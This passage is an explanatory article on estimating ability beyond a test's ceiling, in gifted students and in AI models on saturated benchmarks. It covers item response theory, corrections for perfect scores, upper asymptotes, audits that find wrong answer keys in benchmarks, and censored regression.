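# Estimating ability above a test's ceiling, in students and in AI systems

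## What a test's ceiling is

A test has a ceiling when its questions can't distinguish between the most able test-takers. Psychologists who work with gifted children have known about this problem for more than a century, and AI developers now face it with language models that answer nearly every question on a test correctly. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, offers several methods for estimating the ability of such test-takers.

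Suppose A and B both answer all fifty questions on a test correctly, but B is much more able. Because their results are identical on every question, weighting the questions differently can't reveal the gap. Harder questions might reveal it. So might a very large number of easy questions, if A makes mistakes slightly more often than B, or other data, such as how long each of them took. Without any of these, an estimate of the gap has to come from an assumption.

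### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston) defines an item as a question, problem or task on a test. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability, written θ, and the item's properties. The test-taker can be a student or an AI system. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies the same models to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare their systems.

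The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after Georg Rasch. Each item has a single property, its difficulty b, which lies on the same scale as ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success, P, is 50%. A test-taker with ability θ = 2 facing an item with difficulty b = 1 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and its unit is the logit. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. Analysts therefore fix it by convention, such as by setting the average difficulty to zero.

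The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which governs how sharply success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the test-taker one logit above the item succeeds 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a test-taker one logit below it succeeds 12% of the time instead of 27%. A three-parameter version gives P a floor to allow for guessing, around 25% on a question with four options. The floor matters mostly for weak test-takers.

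For an AI model that gives the same answer on every run, P is best read as the share of items of a given difficulty that it gets right. All three versions also give each test-taker a single number for ability. Truong and Koyejo warn that benchmarks often mix several skills, so two AI models with the same average score may be good at different things.

In the one-parameter model, the ratio of two test-takers' odds of success is the same on every item. If A has ability θ = 6 and B has θ = 8, B's odds are always exp(2), or about 7.4, times A's. On an item of difficulty 0, A fails about once in 404 attempts and B about once in 2,982. The difference between them shows only in these failures, which are so rare that a test of fifty such items will seldom contain one.

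### How information runs out

Statisticians measure this loss using information, which R. A. Fisher defined as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate (Baker and Kim, 2017, *The Information Function*). In the one-parameter model, an item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's probability of a correct answer. It is highest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance of success, and almost zero when success is nearly certain. Test information, I(θ), is the sum over the items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I(θ).

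Take a test of fifty items, ten at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The one-parameter model gives these values:

| Ability θ | Expected score out of 50 | Chance of a perfect score | Test information | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | under 0.001% | 8.53 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 40.5 | under 0.001% | 6.14 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 13% | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 75% | 0.28 | 1.89 |
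| 8 | 50.0 | 96% | 0.04 | 5.08 |

A and B, at 6 and 8, will both get full marks in nearly three sittings out of four. The standard error is of little practical use at these levels, because the most common result is a perfect score, for which the usual estimate of ability is infinite.

Well above the hardest item, each further logit of ability divides the information by about 2.72. Adding more questions of the same kind is therefore very inefficient. To measure B with the precision that the test achieves at θ = 2, a tester would need about 7,900 items in the same mix of difficulties, but only 25 items of difficulty 8.

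High discrimination makes measurement above a test's ceiling worse. Highly discriminating items measure very well near their own difficulty, but the information they provide drops off quickly above it. In the two-parameter model, an item provides information equal to a²P(1 − P). Four logits above the item's difficulty, this is 0.018 for an item with a = 1 but only 0.0013 for one with a = 2.

### Four things called a ceiling

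People use "ceiling" for at least four different limits, and the remedies are not the same.

The most obvious kind of ceiling is a test's maximum score. MATH-500, for example, is a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 99.2% on it for OpenAI's o3 model, so a later model could beat o3 by at most four problems.

In the strict sense, a test's ceiling is the ability above which it no longer tells test-takers apart. Useful information usually runs out before the maximum score. On the fifty-item test above, the standard error passes one logit at about θ = 4.7, where the expected score is 49. If one logit is the worst precision a tester will accept, the ceiling is there, and someone who scores 49 has already reached it. The threshold is a matter of judgement, because information declines gradually and never quite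 reaches zero. Hansen (1992), in *Discovering highly gifted students*, repeats a popular comparison with a five-foot measuring stick, which cannot distinguish a child of five feet from one of almost seven. The comparison is a good one, except that a stick ends at a definite mark.

Faulty items can also hold the highest attainable score below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, graded by automated checks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some checks, for example, required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. If all 82 tasks were truly impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The best reported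 score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that failed about a fifth of the tasks may have had little room to improve. The limit was not strict, though, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports similar problems with SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement.

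The fourth limit lies in the scoring tables. Intelligence tests for children use tables called norms to convert a raw score, the points a child earns, into a standing among children of the same age. On the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, fifth edition, the norms for each subtest originally stopped at 19. For children aged between six years and six years three months, all twenty raw scores from 39 to 58 on the Block Design subtest became a 19. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the top of the subtest scale to 28, so that a raw score of 39 still gives 19 but 58 gives 28. In a sample of 108 highly gifted children, about 43% gained a higher full-scale IQ from the change, and the top score in the group rose from 156 to 162.

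Those children didn't have to be tested again, because their answers already contained the differences that the longer table recovered. A longer table helps less with older children. For children aged from eleven years to eleven years and three months, the original top score of 19 covered only raw scores from 52 to 58, and 58 is the maximum on Block Design. That leaves few raw scores for a longer table to separate, and a child who reaches the maximum needs harder items.

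### Saturated benchmarks

AI researchers more often speak of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and have come near the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. To measure this they take the five best scores, from s₁ down to s₅, and divide the gap between the first and the fifth by its standard error:

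R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S approaches 1 as the top five scores bunch together and 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, the first and fifth scores were 99.2% and 98.2%. The standard error was 0.034, which gives R = 0.30 and S = 0.92.

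Akhtar and colleagues computed the index, S, for 60 text benchmarks. They labeled 29 of them highly saturated, meaning S was at least 0.7, and 14 of those had S of at least 0.9. The highly saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

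The figure of 29 depends heavily on the choice to divide by √n in the formula above, where the textbook standard error divides by n. This counts the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated merely because of their size. With the full 500, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low saturation on their scale. Only 18.3% of all the benchmarks stay in the same category when the full n is used. The ranking changes much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. So the index is a fair guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but a poor basis for saying that half of them are saturated. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also needs some care, because a larger n lowers the index by itself.

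A more basic difficulty is that the index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, even if that score is well below the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores were only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the leading models score about the same but a better model might still score higher. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found the same pattern on most writing benchmarks, where scores bunch well below the maximum, while saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar's explanation is that writing tasks leave out information that no model could supply, such as the reader's taste, which would put the ceiling in the task itself. This is plausible, but a plateau alone cannot establish it, since models with similar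 training might share the same weaknesses.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the best model scores 100% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth best scores 80%. The benchmark's index is 0.004, which is about as unsaturated as a benchmark can be, but the best model is beyond its ceiling. Saturation describes a benchmark and its top models as a group, so it doesn't show whether a particular test-taker is beyond the test's ceiling.

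### Three questions about a test-taker at the top

We might want to know three different things about A and B, and a method that settles one of them can be useless for the others.

The test score alone is often enough to tell whether A is above the ceiling. On the fifty-item test, someone at θ = 3 would get a perfect score only about six times in a thousand, so full marks are good evidence of an ability above 3, which is then a lower bound. Hansen recounts a similar conclusion that the psychologist Leta Hollingworth reached in 1916. A boy of eight years and four months, "Child E", passed everything on the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale meant for twelve-year-olds and earned some credit at the adult levels. Hollingworth judged that his IQ of 187 had to be an underestimate because the test did not go high enough, but the test could not show how much too low it was.

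Telling whether A is above B takes some observation on which they differ. On items of difficulty 7, A would succeed 27% of the time and B 73%, and ten such items would put B ahead in about 98 sittings out of 100. Ranking two test-takers requires no unit of measurement, but the harder items must call on the same ability as the easier ones. Hansen gives figures for students who had all scored in the 99th percentile on achievement tests for their own grade and then took the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission test. On its scale of 200 to 800, about 2% of them scored 300 or below and about 1% scored above 710. Luck on the day explains some of that spread, but hardly all of it.

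Measuring how far A is from B requires a scale whose units keep their meaning above the ceiling, which is a strong assumption. If it holds, the two logits between them mean that the more able of the two has 7.4 times the other's odds of success on every item, including items that nobody has written yet. The practical difference still varies with the task. At difficulty 7, their success rates are 27% and 73%, while at difficulty 0 both succeed more than 99.7% of the time.

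The extended Wechsler norms do put numbers on such distances, with composite scores up to 210. Raiford and colleagues note that about one child in 20 million should have a full-scale IQ of 180 or more if scores follow the normal curve. Their norms are based on 2,200 children, 16 of whom scored 150 or higher on at least one composite, and on the 108 gifted children. Scores far above 150 therefore depend mostly on the assumption of a normal curve.

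## What a perfect or near-perfect score says about ability

Suppose a test has 25 items, all of difficulty 0, and a test-taker answers every one correctly. In the one-parameter model, someone with ability θ does this with probability P²⁵, where P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Several standard methods of estimating ability from this result give estimates ranging from 2.3 logits to infinity.

### Why maximum likelihood gives infinity

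The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. The probability of a perfect score on this test is 4% at θ = 2, 30% at θ = 3, 64% at θ = 4, 94% at θ = 6 and 99% at θ = 8. It keeps rising as ability increases, so no finite ability fits best and the estimate is infinite.

If x is the number of correct answers, the slope of the log-likelihood is x − 25P, the observed score minus the expected score, so the likelihood peaks where the two are equal. For a score of 24, this gives P = 0.96 and an ability estimate of ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18 logits, with a standard error of 1.02. A score of 25 would require P = 1, which no finite ability reaches, so the method gives no finite estimate. The same is true of a perfect score on a longer test or one whose items vary in difficulty.

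Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, wrote that the sensible response to a perfect score is to "give harder items". Doing so is often inconvenient, and testers still need a number they can record and average with others.

### Subtracting part of a point

The simplest fix is to lower the perfect score slightly and then apply maximum likelihood as usual. Winsteps, a program for fitting the one-parameter model, by default replaces a perfect score of n with n − 0.3. Here 25 becomes 24.7, and the estimate is ln(24.7/0.3) = 4.41 logits.

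The 0.3 deduction is a convention. John Michael Linacre, the program's author, writes in Winsteps' *EXTRSC= extreme score correction for extreme measures* that there is no "correct" value. The statistician Joseph Berkson recommended 0.5, which would give 3.89 logits, and some work by John Tukey points to 0.167, which would give 5.00. A deduction of 0.01 would give 7.82. Linacre advises users to check where the extreme estimates fall and change the setting by 0.1 if they seem too far from the other estimates or too bunched up.

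*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to estimate ability from an extreme score. One uses the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of a perfect score, which is 3.57 logits on the 25-item test. Another adds the squared standard error of the estimate for a score of 24 to that estimate, which gives 4.22. A third uses the lowest ability that differs significantly from the estimate for 24, which is 4.86. Wright thought most of these differences were trivial. His rule of thumb was to place a perfect score 1.0 to 1.2 logits above the score one point lower, which in this case means between 4.18 and 4.38.

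That range is very narrow, given that perfect answers set no upper limit on ability. Wright derived it by assuming that testers wouldn't give someone a test unless they thought it suitable, so a perfect score implies an ability only slightly above the test's range. This assumption is reasonable for a pupil sitting an exam for her own grade, but it doesn't fit a saturated benchmark well, because a developer may run one on a new AI model merely to compare it with older models.

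### Warm's weighted likelihood estimate

Thomas Warm's 1989 method is less arbitrary. He was trying to fix the more general problem that maximum likelihood estimates are too extreme on average, even when they are finite. For a test-taker whose expected score is 22 out of 25, or 1.99 logits, one lucky answer raises the estimate by 0.45 logits but one unlucky answer lowers it by only 0.33, so the errors don't cancel out.

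Frederic Lord had already found a formula for the approximate size of this bias, which the blog of the testing software dexter (2020) derives step by step:

Bias ≈ −J / (2I²), where I = ΣP(1 − P) and J = ΣP(1 − P)(1 − 2P)

At an expected score of 22, the bias is about 0.14 logits. A tester can subtract this from a finite estimate, but the estimate for a perfect score is infinite and stays infinite after the subtraction.

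Warm's solution was to multiply the likelihood by √I(θ), the square root of the test information, and to find the peak of the product. Information falls towards zero at high abilities, so the weight counts against them. If all n items have difficulty 0, the product is proportional to exp((x + ½)θ) / (1 + exp(θ))ⁿ⁺¹. This is the likelihood of scoring x + ½ on a test of n + 1 items, and it peaks at:

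θ = ln((x + ½) / (n − x + ½))

For 25 correct answers out of 25, Warm's estimate is ln(25.5/0.5) = ln 51, or 3.93 logits. The test information at that ability is 0.47, which gives a standard error of 1.46. A score of 24 gives 2.79 logits.

Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, proved that the weighting removes the main part of the bias and, on long tests, leaves the variance the same. He also ran two simulation studies of conventional tests and tests tailored to the test-taker, treating the item properties as known. The new method did better than maximum likelihood and a Bayesian estimate on several criteria over a wide range of abilities.

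An exact calculation later confirmed the result for ordinary scores. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, took 25 items spaced 0.2 logits apart and worked through all 33,554,432 possible patterns of answers. Warm's correction was effective for abilities between −4 and +4 logits. The largest correction, at an ability of 3.6, was 0.23 logits, less than half the standard error. But for perfect scores, Linacre replaced 25 with 24.7, as Winsteps does, and didn't apply Warm's correction to the resulting estimate.

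Warm's estimate is strongly biased downward for a test-taker well above the ceiling, because it can't exceed 3.93 on the 25-item test. Someone with an ability of 6 would get an average estimate of 3.86 over many sittings, more than two logits too low. Warm's proof applies as the number of items grows, and 25 items of difficulty 0 are far too few for it to hold at an ability of 6.

*On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Magis and Verhelst, 2016) proves that Warm's estimate is always finite. The result holds for any pattern of answers to any number of items, in models with one to four parameters and in the main families of models for items that allow partial credit. A finite estimate is therefore no evidence that the test was hard enough. For example, a single correct answer to a single item of difficulty 0 gives an estimate of ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.10 logits.

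### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the test-taker's ability before the test. A common choice is a normal distribution, which testers often read as an assumption about the population that the test-taker comes from. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the posterior mode, meaning the most probable ability after the test, satisfies:

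25(1 − P) = θ/σ²

The left side is the pull of the perfect score towards higher abilities, and the right side is the pull of the prior back towards zero. The two balance at 2.3 logits with σ = 1, 3.4 with σ = 2, 4.0 with σ = 3 and 6.0 with σ = 10. No prior width is the natural choice, and as the prior gets wider the estimate goes back to infinity.

The narrower prior also makes the result look more precise. For the same answers, the usual approximation gives a standard error of 0.57 with σ = 1 and 0.97 with σ = 2. A reader who saw only "2.3 ± 0.57" might think the test had measured this person rather well.

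Wright proposed expressing a prior more intuitively, as a set of imaginary items on which the test-taker got half the marks. With N imaginary items at the test's own difficulty, the estimate for a perfect score on the 25-item test is ln(50/N + 1). One imaginary item gives ln 51, or 3.93 logits, the same as Warm's estimate. Two items give 3.26, only slightly more than the 3.18 that maximum likelihood gives for a score of 24. Wright therefore noted that a tester who used two would probably have to apply the same prior to everyone's scores to keep those with perfect scores ahead.

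Wright's equivalent of a standard deviation of 1 is four imaginary items. They give an estimate of 2.60 logits, while the normal prior gives 2.3, because the normal curve falls off more steeply at high abilities. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the prior's tail as well as its width, and a perfect score on easy items can't provide much evidence about that tail.

Warm's estimate matches one of Wright's because Warm's weight is mathematically a prior too, the Jeffreys prior. According to dexter, Warm saw the connection but didn't accept the interpretation. A Bayesian has to use different priors for two groups with different distributions of ability, even if they take the same test, but keeps the same prior when one group takes two tests of the same ability. Warm's weight depends only on the test, so it is the same for both groups and changes between the two tests.

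Two people with the same answers get the same estimate, which is attractive. Above the ceiling, though, the estimate mainly reflects the difficulty of the items the tester chose. A test-taker who correctly answers all 25 items on a test of difficulty 0 gets 3.93 logits. If the same person then correctly answers all 25 items on a test of difficulty 3, the second test alone gives 6.93.

Here are the main estimates for 25 correct answers out of 25, with the chance that someone of exactly that ability would get a perfect score:

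| Method | Estimate in logits | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 3.4 | 43% |
| Ability with an even chance of a perfect score | 3.57 | 50% |
| Score lowered by 0.5 | 3.89 | 60% |
| Warm's estimate | 3.93 | 62% |
| Score lowered by 0.3 | 4.41 | 74% |
| Score lowered by 0.167 | 5.00 | 85% |
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 100% |

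### What the answers support on their own

We can avoid choosing between these by asking which abilities the perfect score rules out. If the probability of getting each item right is P, the probability of getting all 25 right is P²⁵. This equals 5% when P = 0.887, which corresponds to an ability of θ = ln(0.887/0.113), or about 2.06 logits. Anyone below 2.06 would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so 2.06 is a 95% lower bound on the test-taker's ability.

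The same reasoning gives no upper bound. A perfect score is almost certain at an ability of 8 or 80, so it isn't evidence against either value.

Warm's estimate of 3.93 has a standard error of 1.46, so the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 1.08 to 6.79. The lower limit is much too low, because someone with an ability of 1.08 would get a perfect score only about once in 1,500 sittings. The upper limit has no justification, because a perfect score is more likely at any ability above 6.79 than at any ability inside the interval.

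Adding items raises the lower bound on ability slowly. The bound is 3.49 logits for a perfect score on 100 items of difficulty 0 and 5.81 for a perfect score on 1,000, so making the test ten times as long adds about 2.3 logits. Using harder items raises the bound much faster, because adding one logit to every item's difficulty adds one logit to the bound. A perfect score on 25 items of difficulty 3 gives a lower bound of 5.06 logits, and reaching the same bound with items of difficulty 0 would take about 475 of them.

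The bound holds only if the item difficulties are right and success on one item does not make success on the next more likely for reasons other than ability. If the items have four options and a weak test-taker can guess, the bound drops from 2.06 to 1.73. If an AI model saw the answers during training, the bound may be uninformative about its ability. These are ordinary conditions for any test, and a tester can check most of them. The finite estimates require all of them, plus an assumption about abilities beyond the test.

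### Slips and wrong answer keys

A near-perfect score, unlike a perfect one, gives a finite maximum likelihood estimate of ability. For example, a score of 97% on items of difficulty 0 gives an estimate of ln(0.97/0.03), or 3.48 logits. This treats the 3% of failures as a sign of limited ability, but they may have other causes.

A very able student sometimes misreads a question or marks the wrong box. In data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, models also occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the test's answer key is wrong on an item, a test-taker who knows the right answer loses the mark, and abler test-takers are more likely to lose marks this way.

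The four-parameter model allows for such failures with an upper asymptote, d, which is the highest success rate that an item permits even to a test-taker of unlimited ability:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the floor for guessing, a the discrimination and b the difficulty. With c = 0, a = 1 and b = 0, a success rate of P corresponds to θ = ln(P/(d − P)). A score of 97% then gives very different abilities depending on d:

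| Upper asymptote d | Ability in logits for a score of 97% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 |
| 0.99 | 3.88 |
| 0.98 | 4.57 |
| 0.97 | infinite |

At a score of 97%, allowing for two percentage points of slips or wrong keys raises the ability estimate by more than a logit, and allowing for three makes the score equivalent to a perfect one. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. On a test of 500 items, the 95% margin of error around 97% is about 1.5 points each way. If d = 1, that range corresponds to abilities between 3.1 and 4.2 logits. If d = 0.98, the lower end is 3.6 and there is no upper end, because 98.5% is above the asymptote.

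Assuming that d = 1 when it is lower artificially limits how high the ability estimates can go. If everyone slips on 1% of items, even a test-taker of unlimited ability will score about 99%, and their estimated ability will settle near ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 logits however long the test is. With 2% slips, it will settle near 3.89.

Slips also make easy items less useful for distinguishing A from B, whose abilities are 6 and 8. If both slip on 1% of items, A's failure rate on items of difficulty 0 rises from about 0.25% to 1.25%, and B's from about 0.03% to 1.03%. The gap barely changes, but chance variation is much larger, so a tester would need about eight times as many items to detect the gap.

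Slips and wrong keys can have the same effect on a total score, but they affect individual items differently. Slips slightly lower the upper asymptote of every item. A wrong key pulls down the upper asymptote of only one item, towards zero, so two wrong keys among a hundred items limit a flawless test-taker to 98%. A wrong key also reduces the item's discrimination (*Rasch Dichotomous Model vs Birnbaum 3-PL Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, on the Rasch community's website). A tester who finds a wrongly keyed item can delete it, but slips can't be removed this way because they affect every item.

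Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced the extra parameter, d, and tried it on four sets of test data. It improved the fit in only two, and the students' ability estimates generally stayed the same. These results were a fair reason to leave d out for most students, but they are weaker evidence about students near the top, where the table above shows that small changes in d matter most.

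The idea then went unused for about 25 years, according to the literature review in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*. Work on psychopathology helped revive it, but later simulations directly studied able test-takers. Jian, Dai and Peng found in 2007 that occasional errors by able people on easy items caused relatively large biases on fixed tests, and that the four-parameter model could reduce these biases. In 2009 Rulison and Loken found a similar benefit on computerized tests for able students who missed the first two items.

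Linacre (2004), in *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes*, calls asymptotes "notoriously difficult to estimate" and suggests that this is why Lord seems to have abandoned the model. Suppose 50 test-takers have abilities far above the difficulty of an item whose upper asymptote is 0.99. There is about a 61% chance that none of them fails it, and the data would then look the same as if the asymptote were 1. Most tests therefore cannot detect, item by item, the difference between asymptotes of 0.98 and 0.99, even though it changes the ability estimate of someone scoring 97% by 0.7 logits.

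### Two audits of AI benchmarks

The upper asymptote is more useful to AI researchers than it was to schools, because benchmarks contain many faulty items and the best models get close to the maximum score. Two groups have fitted the four-parameter model to AI benchmarks on a large scale.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the group added four weak ones so that some models would fail the easier items. One neural network estimated each model's ability, and another estimated the four properties of each item. The four-parameter formula combined these estimates into a predicted success rate. The predictions were right for 80% of the answers that the networks had not seen, compared with about 72% for conventional fitting methods.

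Zhou and colleagues call the upper asymptote an item's feasibility. Feasibility was lowest, on average, in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult science questions, and highest in the much easier ARC-C and HellaSwag. They concluded that many of the science questions were badly designed, with descriptions too vague or incomplete for even a strong model to settle on an answer.

This may be true of some questions, but the evidence isn't strong. The fit estimated four properties of each item from only 12 right-or-wrong answers, and an item that all the best models fail could be either faulty or too hard for them. The rankings of the 11 benchmarks suggest that the fit failed to separate the two. The three most difficult benchmarks are also the three with the lowest feasibility, and across all 11 the rank correlation between difficulty and feasibility is −0.95. Faulty questions are probably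 more common in advanced science than in everyday reasoning, but that alone probably wouldn't produce so strong a correlation.

Another of their findings supports the same conclusion. On the fitted scale, few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy for those models. But TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond challenged many of the models in the study. If no item is hard for a model, the fit must attribute the model's failures to something else, such as low feasibility or weak discrimination, and these two benchmarks ranked lowest on both.

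Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a much larger panel of 114 models, dating from 2023 to 2026. They dropped models whose answers were too similar to another model's. The 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks. In three of these, the task is to answer a factual or mathematical question correctly, and in the other four it is to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. Six of the 114 were reward models, which developers use to score other AI models' responses during training.

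About 8% of the items were no use for the analysis because every model except the reward models gave the same answer. These models got most of those items right, but on 27 their shared answer differed from the answer key.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities, mainly from items on which better models did better, and then fitted each remaining item separately. Letting the computer choose d freely didn't work very well. The computer put d above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 items and sometimes settled on a poor solution, such as d = 0.73 for an item with a wrong key. So they fitted every item twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well each version explained the answers. If d = 0 fits better, the more able models are less likely to agree with the key, as expected when the key is wrong.

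This test flagged 874 items, or about 5%. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key, excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste. Of all 874, 81% either had a wrong key or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the items that the test didn't flag. A much cruder method, counting how many of the ten best models reject the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using strong models, and the four-parameter model adds a little.

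Land and Bikel acknowledge a weakness in the 95% figure. They couldn't check 20,000 items by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge which keys were wrong, based on strong models' arguments for and against each one. The method flags items where strong models' answers differ from the key, and another strong model then grades the results. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that can't rule out mistakes that many models share. Land and Bikel inspected the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real errors but sometimes marked a key as correct when the item had no single right answer.

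Most of the faults found by hand were mundane. Some came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark. In one item, the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Builders of new benchmarks had copied other errors, without checking, from older ones such as the arithmetic set GSM8K. Some items had no single best answer. In one geometry item, both responses correctly gave an angle of 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps, but the key listed only the paragraph as correct.

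The flagged items made up 5 of the 1,296 in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, but 112 of the 349 in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. If every flagged item had a wrong key, a flawless test-taker would score 99.6% on the first and 68% on the second. Lowering the maximum GSM8K score to 99.6% raises the ability estimate for a score of 97% only from 3.48 to 3.61 logits, if we treat all the items as having difficulty 0. The estimate for a score of 99% rises from 4.60 to 5.08.

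Land and Bikel's audit flagged only 6 of 165 items in GPQA Diamond, which Zhou and colleagues, using a smaller and weaker panel of models, had suspected of poor design. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they had decided in advance to trust answer keys written and checked by experts. They thought the weaker models were guessing at random on these questions while the stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer, which looks just like a wrong key in the data. Some of the six might still be real errors, but the pattern that Zhou and colleagues attributed to bad questions probably arose mostly because too few models could answer them.

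Wrong keys are easier to find with a larger panel of models, and Zhou and colleagues had 12. When Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with fewer models, the share of wrong keys among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

A score above the asymptote is itself suspicious. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model near the top of one leaderboard, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because they didn't have access to Skywork's training data. The case resembles that of GPT-5.2, which solved tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible.

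Neither audit can estimate the asymptote precisely enough to interpret a near-perfect score, since both are better at finding badly broken items than at distinguishing an asymptote of 0.98 from one of 0.99. Reading the failures is often more practical. A model that scores 97% on 500 items has failed only 15, and an expert can examine each one. Unlike a student, an AI model can also attempt the same item many times. If it fails every time, the item is either faulty or too hard for it, while an occasional failure on an easy item looks more like a slip.

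Suppose the expert finds that all 15 keys were wrong and that the model's answers were right. The expert should then check some of the other 485 keys, because deleting only the items that a model failed inflates its score. If those keys are correct, the model has a perfect score on 485 items. A lower bound of 5.08 logits then replaces the estimate of 3.48, again with no upper bound.

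## Corrections that assume how ability is distributed

A perfect score sets no upper limit on one person's ability, but a tester usually has other people's scores too. If 80% of a class scored below the maximum, their scores show most of the shape of the distribution. The tester can then assume that the distribution continues in the same pattern above the ceiling and work out where the students with perfect scores probably fall.

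### Censored regression

Statisticians call a score censored if they know only that the true value is at or above some limit. The economist James Tobin published a regression model for censored data in 1958, now known as the Tobit model. Hujar (2022), in *Combatting Ceiling Effects*, describes how it applies to school tests. Each student has a latent score y\*, which is the score they would get on a test without a ceiling:

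y\* = xβ + ε

Here x is what the analyst knows about the student, such as last year's score, and β is its weight. The error ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The observed score is y = min(y\*, c), where c is the ceiling.

The likelihood has two parts, where φ is the density of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point:

Score y below the ceiling: (1/σ) φ((y − xβ)/σ)

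Score at the ceiling: 1 − Φ((c − xβ)/σ)

For each student who scored below the ceiling, the analyst takes the probability density of that score, as in ordinary regression. For each student at the ceiling, the analyst takes the probability of a latent score of c or higher. The analyst then multiplies these values together and picks the β and σ that make the product largest.

Suppose latent scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of students are at the ceiling. The ceiling is then at 0.84, because 20% of a normal curve's area lies above that point. The average latent score of the students at the ceiling is φ(0.84)/0.20, or 1.40, where φ is the standard normal density. If the analyst treats the capped scores as true scores, the class average is −0.11. Replacing each 0.84 with 1.40 raises it to 0, the true average.

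The correction works for the class as a whole but gives every student at the ceiling the same estimate, 1.40. If latent scores do follow a normal curve, the middle 90% of these students have latent scores between 0.88 and 2.33. Adding last year's scores to the model separates them. If those scores correlate 0.8 with this year's, a student at the ceiling who scored 2 last year gets an estimate of 1.72, and one who scored 1 gets 1.31. The difference between these estimates comes entirely from last year's test. A Bayesian estimate that uses a normal prior for one person's ability also can't distinguish between students at the ceiling without other information.

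### A heavier tail

The scores below the ceiling can't confirm the shape of the curve above it. Suppose the distribution is exactly normal up to 0.84 and then falls off exponentially, with no jump where the two curves meet. The observed scores would look the same as before, but the latent scores above the ceiling would be higher:

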